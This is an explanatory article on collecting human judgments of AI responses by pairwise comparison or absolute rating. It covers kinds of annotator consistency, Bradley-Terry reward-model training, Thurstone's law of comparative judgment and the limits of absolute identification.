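# Pairwise comparison and absolute rating in collecting human preference data

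## What are annotators asked to do, and what does consistency mean?

Pairwise comparison and absolute rating are two ways of collecting judgments from people, called annotators, about the quality of things such as essays, photographs or an AI system's answers. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two items and says which is better, and can sometimes call a tie. In absolute rating, the annotator scores a single item on a fixed scale, for example from 1 to 7. Psychologists have long used both methods, and L. L. Thurstone published a statistical theory of comparison in 1927.

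AI developers now collect human judgments of chatbot responses to train chatbots. By default, they ask annotators to choose between two responses, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One common justification is that people are more consistent when they choose between responses than when they score them. Whether that is true depends partly on what "consistent" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different properties.

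### One prompt, two tasks

Suppose someone asks an AI system why bread goes stale and how to keep it fresh. Response A correctly explains that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises and makes it firm, and that refrigeration speeds this up. Response B is warmer and more certain, and many people would believe it, but it wrongly says that bread just dries out and will stay soft for days in the fridge.

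Under absolute rating, an annotator reads response A by itself and gives it a 5. Later, perhaps after a dozen unrelated responses, she reads response B and gives it a 6. She needs some idea of what a 5 means and has to keep it steady from one item to the next. Under pairwise comparison, she sees A and B side by side and picks B, without having to decide whether either is any good. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) mainly argued for comparing chatbot conversations because each comparison involves only two of them, so the annotator needs no standard that holds across the whole batch.

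Apart from the form of the answer, rating and comparison tasks can use the same instructions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) told annotators in both tasks to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their subjective judgment. Those rating responses used a 1 to 7 scale, and those comparing them chose response 1, response 2 or "equal". Some comparison tasks also record how strong the preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, gave participants five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Participants were still judging one response against the other, even though the options resemble a rating scale.

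### What the labels are for

A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgments to predict how good a response is. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a given prompt and response. Ratings can train it directly: Bansal and colleagues rescaled each score to lie between 0 and 1, then adjusted the model to shrink the squared gap between its output and the score. A choice supplies no number to aim at. Training instead takes the model's outputs for the two responses, r(A) and r(B), and turns their difference into a predicted probability that the annotator picks B:

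P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and training raises the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on differences between outputs, so adding 10 to every output would not change them. Developers then use the trained reward model in place of the annotators. They can generate many responses and keep the one with the highest output, or they can use the output as the reward in reinforcement learning, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

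In the influential early paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the one they preferred, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because they "found it much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially for the robots.

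They reported this from experience and gave no figures. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores, but with labels that a computer derived from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, and on Atari neither format won consistently. Computed labels contain no human inconsistency, so the test evaluates the learning algorithm but not the claim about people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes the popularity of comparisons to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice.

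### Four meanings of "consistent"

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different people give the same label to the same item or pair. If nine annotators in ten pick B, it is high. Test-retest consistency concerns one person: does the annotator who picked B today pick B again next week, with her earlier answer hidden? (In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 repeats.)

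Annotators can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other, because their tastes can be stable but different. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a mild case of this. Annotators scored pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and when they rescored a pair after a long delay, with its order reversed, no one's score changed by more than one point. Different annotators largely agreed about the responses' form, but their judgments of meaning and their overall judgments were more subjective.

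Disagreement between annotators may be noise or a real difference in taste, so a low agreement figure needs careful interpretation. It is harder to explain by taste why one annotator would score identical material differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This case was among 44 already selected for large gaps in scores, so it shows how unstable a score can be but not how often this happens.

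An annotator comparing three responses in pairs may also make inconsistent choices, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all. Scores can't form a cycle because numbers always have an order. Avoiding cycles is weak evidence of care when there are few responses. With three responses and no ties, only two of the eight possible sets of choices are cyclic, so an annotator choosing at random would avoid a cycle three times in four. Pooled choices can also form a cycle when no individual annotator's do. If three annotators rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

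The remaining sense of consistency is agreement between the two formats. The annotator who scored B at 6 and A at 5 and then chose B was consistent in this sense. She would have been inconsistent if she had chosen A, even if she would give the same answers again next week. Bansal and colleagues converted scores into implied choices and found that these matched the direct choices on only 40.6% of 500 pairs judged by people, counting "equal" as a separate answer. On the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the match rate calculated from their figures is about two thirds. Liang and colleagues found disagreement on roughly a third of their conversation pairs, but the scores came from users and the choices from experts, so some of it is ordinary disagreement between people.

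A claim that choices are more consistent than scores has to mean either that different people agree more when they choose, or that one person more often gives the same answer again. The other senses of consistency can't show that one format is more consistent than the other, because cycles arise only in choices, and agreement between the formats describes both together.

### Reliability and validity

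Reliability is how repeatable a measurement is, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. In the bread example, ten annotators who know nothing about starch might all choose B, then all choose B again a month later, with scores that also favour B. Their labels would be perfectly reliable. But if the developer wanted to know which response is more accurate, every label would be wrong, and a reward model trained on many such labels would learn to favour confident bad advice.

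Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. In AI training, the shared prejudice may be a liking for confidence, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, or for length, flattery or tidy formatting, which Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data. An annotator who always picks the longer response will repeat her choices perfectly. She will also never produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because lengths have an order.

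However, validity depends on the purpose. If the developer only wanted to know which response people like better, the ten votes for B are good evidence. But the word in the instructions may leave the purpose unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Each annotator can make the same judgments on a retest, so checking for consistency will not reveal that they are judging different things. That requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the task.

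Reliability still matters, because labels that change at random cannot measure much. Artstein and Poesio treat it as a prerequisite, since inconsistency among annotators means that either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. On questions of taste, annotators may also disagree because they want different things.

### Putting a number on agreement

The plainest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

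kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 of the 100 as statements and the other labels 40, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of them. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, which here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

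Correcting for chance can produce a very low score despite high agreement when nearly every label is the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should use what it knows of a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly zero because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. With only one rejection, the data provide almost no evidence on whether the annotators would recognise the same bad pair, so the zero does not mean they were careless. Choices between two responses mostly avoid this problem if the researcher shuffles which response appears on the left, because annotators then choose "left" and "right" about half the time each.

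Basic kappa treats a 5 against a 6 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 7. For scores, researchers therefore often use weighted versions of kappa, or a related statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which can penalise near misses less. Another option is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Some versions ignore differences in annotators' overall leniency, while others require the scores themselves to match. If one annotator scores three essays 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 5, 6 and 7, the first kind gives a perfect 1 and the second gives one third.

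Kendall's W measures agreement on order alone. Each annotator ranks the same items, and the researcher adds up the ranks each item received. If three annotators rank three essays identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, as far apart as they can be, and W is 1. If the rankings differ so that every total is 6, W is 0.

### Why studies turn ratings into orderings

Raw agreement can exaggerate how much more consistent choices are than scores, because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Suppose annotators agree on 70% of two-way choices and give exactly the same score, on a seven-point scale, to 40% of single responses. Two people guessing at random, with every option equally likely, would agree on half of the choices and one seventh of the scores. Correcting for this chance agreement gives 0.40 for the choices and 0.30 for the scores, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to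 0.10.

The second figure assumes that people spread their scores evenly, which they rarely do. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above 4. If annotators used only 5, 6 and 7, each equally often, chance agreement would be one third and the corrected figure would fall to 0.10, even with the same 40% raw agreement.

There is a deeper mismatch, which no correction for chance can repair. Exact agreement on scores requires two people to use the scale in the same way, and agreement on choices does not. Take five responses scored by two annotators:

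| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Same score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 7 | no |
| Q | 5 | 6 | no |
| R | 4 | 5 | no |
| S | 3 | 3 | yes |
| T | 2 | 2 | yes |

The two annotators gave the same score to two of the five responses (40%), but they ranked all five in the same order, so they agree on all ten possible pairs. Agreement is therefore 40% or 100%, depending on whether it is measured by exact scores or by order. Published figures can be even harder to compare. Bansal and colleagues reported agreement among people as an average gap of 1.08 points for scores and as 62.7% for choices, and neither figure converts into the other.

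To compare ratings with pairwise comparisons, researchers convert both to a common form, normally a ranking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts score and compare the same Chinese paintings. For each expert, they ranked the 50 paintings in each category twice, once by the expert's scores and once by applying the Elo system used in chess to the expert's choices. They then calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, for each set.

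The conversion discards how far apart two scores were and turns equal scores into ties, which researchers must then count as agreement, count as disagreement or exclude. It also doesn't equalise the amount of work behind the rankings. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each expert's ranking on a given aesthetic quality drew on 50 scores in one format and 612 choices in the other, and the researchers ran separate controls for that difference.

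## How does Thurstone's law turn choices into a scale?

A ranking puts items in order without showing how far apart they are. Choices can also show distances, because people do not always choose the same way. If annotators prefer essay A to essay B 95% of the time, but prefer B to essay C only 55% of the time, A is probably further above B than B is above C. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned this idea into an equation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*.

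Thurstone came to the problem through his teaching. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled asking students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, instead of which of two weights felt heavier. He tabulated the proportion who chose each item in every pair and looked for a theory that fitted the whole table. He reasoned that with a good enough theory, he could erase some of the proportions and calculate them from the rest.

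### Impressions that vary

Thurstone assumed that an item does not make the same impression every time. An annotator might find an answer about stale bread fairly good today and slightly better or worse next week. He called each impression a discriminal process, a term he chose to leave open whether it was mental or physiological. The most common impression an item makes determines its scale value, S, which later writers called its latent quality.

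On any one occasion the impression may lie above or below the usual one, and the distance between the two is the discriminal deviation. The standard deviation of an item's impressions is its discriminal dispersion, σ. Ambiguous items have large dispersions. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, the earlier article that contains the derivation, Thurstone gave the examples of beautiful but unusual handwriting and a specimen in a foreign language, which judges might mark up or down for reasons unrelated to the writing.

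When an annotator compares two items, each makes an impression on her, and the gap between the two impressions is called the discriminal difference. She picks the item that seems better at that moment. Impressions vary from one comparison to the next, so the item that usually seems worse will sometimes win.

Nobody can observe these impressions directly, so the scale has no natural spacing. Thurstone chose the spacing that makes each item's impressions follow a normal curve. For a single observer, he regarded this as a definition of the scale rather than an assumption about the mind. The choice can still be tested, because a spacing that produces a normal curve for one item may not produce one for its neighbours. Thurstone reported that the curves were close to normal in most of his experiments, though not for certain stimuli.

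### From a proportion to a distance

Suppose items 1 and 2 have scale values S1 and S2 and dispersions σ1 and σ2. The derivation takes four steps.

1. On each occasion, the discriminal difference equals S1 − S2, plus item 1's deviation, minus item 2's deviation. The deviations average out to zero, so the mean difference is S1 − S2.
2. The differences vary around that mean with a standard deviation of √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2). Here r is the correlation between the two deviations in the same judgment. (It has nothing to do with r(A), the output of a reward model.)
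3. The annotator picks item 1 whenever the difference is positive. The proportion of times she picks it is therefore the share of the normal curve of differences that lies above zero.
4. That share depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Call this number x12. A table of the normal curve gives it for any proportion: 0 for 50%, about 0.71 for 76%, and 1 for 84%.

The mean difference is therefore x12 standard deviations, which is the law of comparative judgment:

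S1 − S2 = x12 × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Only x12 comes directly from the choices. It changes slowly when the proportion choosing one item is near 50% and quickly when it is near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.025, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.27. An error of one percentage point therefore distorts the distance about eleven times as much near 99% as near 50%, and Thurstone gave extreme proportions less weight when he combined results from many pairs. If everyone picks A over B every time, A is better, but x12 is infinite and the law gives no finite estimate of how much better. For the same reason, a perfectly consistent annotator's choices would give the order of the items but not the distances between them.

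The derivation also requires the annotator to choose, however small the difference, so Thurstone excluded "equal" answers. He conceded that people may not respond reliably to very small differences, but he thought the effect on the results was probably minor. Modern researchers often allow ties and need a rule for them. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a choice in each direction and dropped the pairs that people said they could not compare. Statisticians have also built ties into the model itself, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several such extensions.

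### The five cases

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve with any amount of data. If every pair of items can have its own r, each new proportion adds another unknown. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each simpler to use than the last but based on stronger assumptions.

| Case | Added assumption | S1 − S2 equals |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times; r is the same for every pair | x12 × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
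| II | Many people judge each pair once; their impressions of an item follow a normal curve | the same |
| III | r is zero | x12 × √(σ1² + σ2²) |
| IV | Dispersions differ only a little | 0.707 × x12 × (σ1 + σ2) |
| V | All dispersions are equal, and serve as the unit | 1.414 × x12 |

Case I needs at least five items. One item can serve as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and r. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten equations.

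Case II matters most for AI training data, where developers pool choices from many annotators. Thurstone could define one observer's scale so that her impressions followed a normal curve, but for a group he had to assume a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about stale bread. Perhaps 76 know nothing about starch and would always choose the confident wrong answer, while 24 know better and would always choose the correct one. Or perhaps all 100 are unsure, and each would choose the wrong answer 76% of the time. The expected proportion is 76% either way, so the law assigns the same distance whether people consistently disagree with each other or each person wavers. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases.

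Thurstone himself came to doubt the assumption for some topics. In a later retrospect, he wrote that one could hardly expect a normal curve for people's liking of artichokes, oysters or corn bread. By then he was working on a method that built the scale from each person's own repeated judgments, so that the shape of the group's preferences could be measured instead of assumed.

Case III sets r to zero. Thurstone saw two opposing influences on r. An annotator in a generous mood may see both items as better than usual, so the items' deviations rise and fall together and r is positive. Contrast pushes r below zero, because an unusually good item can make the one beside it look worse.

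The gap implied by a win rate depends on r. With equal dispersions, a 76% win rate implies a gap of 1.0 dispersion units if r is zero. If r is 0.5, the gap is only 0.7, because the shared mood removes some of the noise and a smaller difference is enough to win that often. If r is −0.5, the gap is 1.2. Thurstone thought contrast was strong for simple stimuli such as weights and shades of grey and slight for complex ones such as handwriting or children's drawings, so he considered zero a safe value for the complex ones. Experiments had not yet confirmed this judgment.

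Case IV replaces the square root with a simple sum, which made the arithmetic manageable by hand. Case V simplifies further by assuming that every item has the same dispersion. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that the equal-dispersion assumption "should not be made without experimental test". It nevertheless became the standard version. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, a 2022 review of the method's use in exams, cites the assessment researcher Tom Bramley as observing that Thurstone himself seems to have used Case V more than any other.

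### Predicting a pair that nobody has compared

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 76% of the time, and B to response C 76% of the time. Nobody has compared A with C. Under Case V, the calculation runs as follows:

- A proportion of 76% gives x = 0.706, so each gap is 1.414 × 0.706, or about 1.0 dispersion units.
- The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, about 2.0.
- Dividing by 1.414 turns this back into x = 1.41, which corresponds to a proportion of 92%.

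A should therefore beat C about 92% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 80% of the time in a large sample, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Thurstone had this test in mind when he imagined erasing proportions from his table. Ten items give 45 pairs but only nine gaps to estimate, so plenty of data is left for checking.

Thurstone also proposed a graphical test that uses two items, a and b, as standards. Every other item has one x value from its comparison with a and another from its comparison with b, and these two values give the item's point on the graph. If the points fall on a straight line, the normal curve fits. If the line also has a slope of one, the dispersions are equal.

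### Equal win rates, unequal gaps

Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that equal win rates mean equal distances only when the dispersions are equal. Psychologists of the time skipped the tests and relied on the principle that differences people notice equally often are equal.

Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each more ambiguous than the last. If A's dispersion is the unit, B's is 1.5 and C's is 2.25. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. B beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B equally often, because the second gap and the noise around it are both 1.5 times as large as the first. Case V would give two equal gaps of about 0.78.

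Such an error can be hard to detect. Case V predicts from the two 71% figures that C will beat A 86.6% of the time, while the true figure, given the unequal dispersions, is 84.5%. Telling these apart would take more than a thousand judgments of C against A.

Equal gaps can also produce unequal win rates. Suppose B and C have the same scale value, 2 units above A, but A and B have dispersions of 1 while C, which divides opinion, has a dispersion of 3. B beats A 92% of the time, C beats A only 74% of the time, and B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other. No set of Case V scores can fit all three results, because two items that tie with each other must have the same score and therefore the same win rate against A.

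The advantage reverses against a strong opponent. If D lies 2 units above B and C and has a dispersion of 1, B beats D 8% of the time and C beats D 26% of the time. An AI response that divides opinion could therefore look worse than an equally good one that doesn't when both are compared with weak responses, and better when both are compared with strong ones. If a developer fits a single score to each response, that score will partly depend on which opponents the response was compared with.

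### The Bradley-Terry model

Most researchers now use a close relative of Case V. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang and colleagues. In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a positive strength, and

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. Taking the logarithm of each strength gives the latent quality, u, and turns the formula into the one already given for reward models, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are u(A) − u(B). This makes the earlier example easy to work by hand. A 76% win rate means odds of 3.17 to 1. Adding the two equal gaps in u multiplies the odds, so A should beat C with odds of about 10 to 1, or 91% of the time, compared with 92% under Case V.

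The difference arises because Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise in each comparison follows a logistic curve, which has somewhat longer tails than the normal curve. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats both models as members of one family that differ in the curve they use. The choice hardly matters for ordinary win rates, but it matters more at the extremes. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Case V predicts that C will beat A about once in 2,000 comparisons, and Bradley-Terry predicts about once in 360.

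Bradley-Terry shares Case V's main weakness. It gives each item a single number, so it cannot represent differences in ambiguity between items. It also cannot represent cycles among choices.

### From the model to a training loss

For a reward model, the latent quality of a response is the number that the model outputs for it. In the usual form of training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, developers minimise the average, over all the pairs in the data, of

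loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

If the model gives both responses the same reward, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on each update.

How much annotators disagree determines the size of the gap between the two rewards. If 76 of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.15, the gap at which the model predicts 76%. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as Thurstone's x12 becomes infinite when everyone makes the same choice, so something other than the loss has to limit the gap.

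Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to account for careless answers. Plain Bradley-Terry predicts that mistakes become extremely rare as the reward gap between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, so a single slip on an obvious pair does not distort the rewards too much.

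Training data for reward models also has far fewer comparisons per item than Thurstone had in mind. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts it with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes. In the data the paper cites, the leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A response in a training set typically appears in just one, which is too few to estimate its win rate. The reward model has to use information from other responses with similar features, and it must also score responses that no one has compared.

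The distances the model learns are therefore only as accurate as its assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several that often fail in practice, including that one number can capture a preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator judged which pair.

### When order is enough

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that many uses require only order consistency, which means that whenever one response is truly better than another, it receives the higher reward. If a developer generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, doubling or cubing every reward doesn't change which response is kept. Even if every probability from the reward model is wrong, the best response can still receive the highest reward.

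They used this argument to justify a simpler method. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether that response had won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally selected better responses than Bradley-Terry did, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Existing reward models with simulated errors supplied the labels in place of human annotators, so the experiment compares training methods but does not measure how consistently people choose.

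Ranking responses correctly also helps in reinforcement learning. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on any reward that does so will improve on the original model. But such rewards may not be equally useful, because reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. Suppose the worst, middle and best responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A chatbot that always gives the middle response averages 1, and so does one that gives the best half the time and the worst half the time. If the best response's reward were 10 instead, the order would be the same, but the second chatbot would average 5 while the first still averaged 1.

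Distances also affect the speed of learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still train a chatbot extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the chatbot is likely to produce. A much less accurate reward model can work better if it spreads those rewards more widely. Correct order is enough for picking the best response in a batch, but reinforcement learning also needs rewards that differ enough to learn from.

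### Does the law show that choosing beats rating?

Later writers often cite the law as evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, cite the 1927 paper for the assumption that people are consistent in relative judgments and inconsistent in absolute ones. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, go further and write that the law "established" the greater reliability of comparisons. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites it to support the claim that comparisons are easier to make, although comparisons were not significantly faster in that study.

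Thurstone assumed that one person, comparing the same two items again, will not always give the same answer. His law models that inconsistency and uses it to estimate how far apart the items are. He collected no ratings for the 1927 paper and did not discuss whether they are more or less reliable than comparisons, so the paper does not show that people are better at comparing. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* also finds little support for this claim in the literature on exams, where researchers say that psychology has established it but rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and the later psychologist Donald Laming.

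The claim does not follow from the equation either. An annotator who could report her impressions exactly as numbers might rate A on one day and B on another. If the two impressions are independent, the difference between her scores has a standard deviation of √(σ1² + σ2²), the same as the noise in a Case III comparison. Choosing and rating are therefore equally noisy when r is zero, and the ratings also record the size of the difference.

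Comparison is less noisy than rating if r is positive, because errors common to both items cancel, or if turning an impression into a number adds error. Either may well be true, but Thurstone set r to zero in the cases people use, and the paper doesn't cover how people assign numbers. If contrast between the items made r negative, comparison would be noisier.

Thurstone's law may not suit long texts. Thurstone applied it to things that people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples and short statements. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* points out that exam scripts are much longer, and cites Bramley's concern that a judge who cannot hold two scripts in mind together may compare each with an internal standard instead. An annotator comparing two long AI responses could do the same, in effect rating each one privately and reporting only which rating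 was higher.

Testing whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate requires experiments that use both methods. Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran some of the first large ones with online workers in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014).

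## Why is it hard to give a single item a stable score?

Thurstone's law leaves open whether people add error when they turn an impression into a number. Psychologists have mostly studied that step with tones, lines, salt solutions and other items much simpler than essays or chatbot responses. In 1956 George Miller pointed out a puzzle in their results. People can tell two neighbouring tones apart perfectly when they hear them as a pair, but they start to confuse tones when they hear them one at a time and have to name each one from a set of more than about five.

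In what psychologists call an absolute identification task, the experimenter takes items that differ in one respect, such as loudness, and numbers them from lowest to highest. On each trial the participant gets one item, gives its number and usually then learns the right answer. Every item has a correct number, so a participant who calls the same tone 4 and later 6 has made a mistake, whereas someone who gives the same essay those two scores might have changed her mind.

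According to Johansson and Ulrich (2025), in *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification*, people can identify perhaps a handful of intensity levels but may be able to tell hundreds apart by comparing them. Rats and pigeons learn to identify intensities very slowly, though they can compare pairs relatively easily.

### How much an answer conveys

Researchers measure performance in bits so that they can compare results for different kinds of stimuli, such as tones and tastes. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each doubling of the options adds one bit, so identifying one of eight equally likely tones takes three bits. The information transmitted is the uncertainty about the item before the answer minus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

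A listener who hears one of eight equally likely tones starts with three bits of uncertainty. If she always knows which of four neighbouring pairs the tone belongs to but has to guess between the two tones in the pair, one bit remains, so her answers transmit two bits. Someone who identifies four equally likely tones without error transmits the same amount. In general, transmitting n bits is equivalent to identifying 2^n equally likely categories without error.

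*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) tabulates the limits found in earlier experiments. Most fall between 1.5 and 3.5 bits, or about 3 to 11 categories.

| What people identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent categories |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
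| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Position on a marked scale | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

Physical references may explain the highest values. Laming (2023) argues in *Autocorrelation in category judgement* that people can distinguish more than about five categories only when such a reference lets them split the range into separate parts. The marks on a scale could do this, and perhaps so could the vertical and horizontal for a tilted line.

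Neither more items nor wider spacing raises the limit much. Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10, with each tone either 6% or 12% higher in frequency than the one below. With the narrower spacing, the students transmitted 1.26 bits regardless of set size. With the wider spacing, they transmitted between 1.39 and 1.52 bits. In a second experiment, steps of 25% spread ten tones over nearly three octaves, and participants transmitted 1.41 bits, equivalent to fewer than three categories.

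The simplest Thurstonian account, in which errors come from a fixed amount of variation in the impressions themselves, does not easily explain these results. If this variation were the only source of error, moving the tones further apart would steadily reduce confusion, but it does so only while the tones are very close together. Other experimenters found that people could identify two neighbouring items almost perfectly when those were the only items in the set, but confused them when they were part of a larger set. The items were no harder to perceive in the larger set, so the errors probably arise when people assign the numbers. People's numerical estimates of magnitude typically vary about a hundred times as much as their judgments of which of two items is greater.

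Most studies find that practice helps only a little. Some musicians can name a note to within a quarter tone, which Laming accepts as a real case of absolute judgment, but the ability is rare and seems to come from musical training.

### The influence of earlier items

People identify the lowest and highest items in a set most accurately and the middle items least accurately. This is partly because they can err in only one direction at the ends of the range. But most errors are only one or two steps, so that limit should affect only items near the ends. Accuracy declines gradually all the way to the centre, so something else must contribute.

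Answers also depend on earlier items. People tend to give a middling tone too high a number after a loud tone and too low a number after a soft one. Psychologists call this pull towards the previous item assimilation. Items from two or more trials back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. Assimilation grows with the difference between the current and previous items, and one pair of experimenters increased it by showing lines more dimly and briefly.

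People seem to rely on the previous item when they judge the current one. Stewart and Chater tested this in 2003 with eight loudness levels, playing each sound at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous loudness had less influence on the answer, and people made more mistakes. If the previous item were only a source of bias, they should have made fewer. In the later experiment with ten tones, students were right more than 98% of the time when the same tone came twice in a row.

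### Judging by differences

Stewart and colleagues built their relative judgment model on this idea. It assumes that people make no use of any lasting memory of how loud or high each item is. With a set of ten tones, the listener proceeds as follows:

1. She compares the new tone with the last one and estimates the difference, for example three steps higher.
2. Earlier differences leak into this estimate, the most recent one most strongly.
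3. She adds the result to the last correct answer. If the last tone was number 4, she arrives at 7.
4. The direction of the difference rules out some answers, because a tone higher than number 4 must be between 5 and 10. Choosing among the remaining answers adds random error, and the more answers remain, the larger the error.

The second step explains both assimilation and contrast. If only the most recent difference leaks in, with weight *a*, and the random error is left aside, then

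answer = current item + *a* × (last item − item before last)

The answer moves towards the previous item, which has a plus sign in the formula, and away from the one before it, which has a minus sign. If a listener hears tones 9, 3 and 5 and the weight *a* is 0.1, she judges the third tone to be 5 + 0.1 × (3 − 9) = 4.4. The best-fitting weights ranged from 0.07 to 0.31 across the experiments.

The fourth step helps to explain why people do better at the ends of the range. Averaged over every possible preceding tone, a listener has 4.6 answers left to choose from when she hears the lowest of ten tones and 6.6 when she hears the fifth. The step also explains why two-item sets are easy, since the direction of the change almost determines the answer. People rarely get the direction wrong. In the experiment with 120 students, 1.2% of answers fell on the wrong side of the previous tone.

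If people add a difference to the last known answer, a false report of that answer should mislead them. Stewart and colleagues gave 19 students false feedback on 5% of trials, one step too high or too low. On the next trial, the students' answers shifted in the same direction by 0.57 of a step on average. Purely relative judgment would have produced a shift of a whole step, so the smaller shift suggests that the students also drew on some older memory. The shift occurred even when the false feedback marked a wrong answer as right, which counts against the rival explanation that students noticed an error and readjusted their whole scale.

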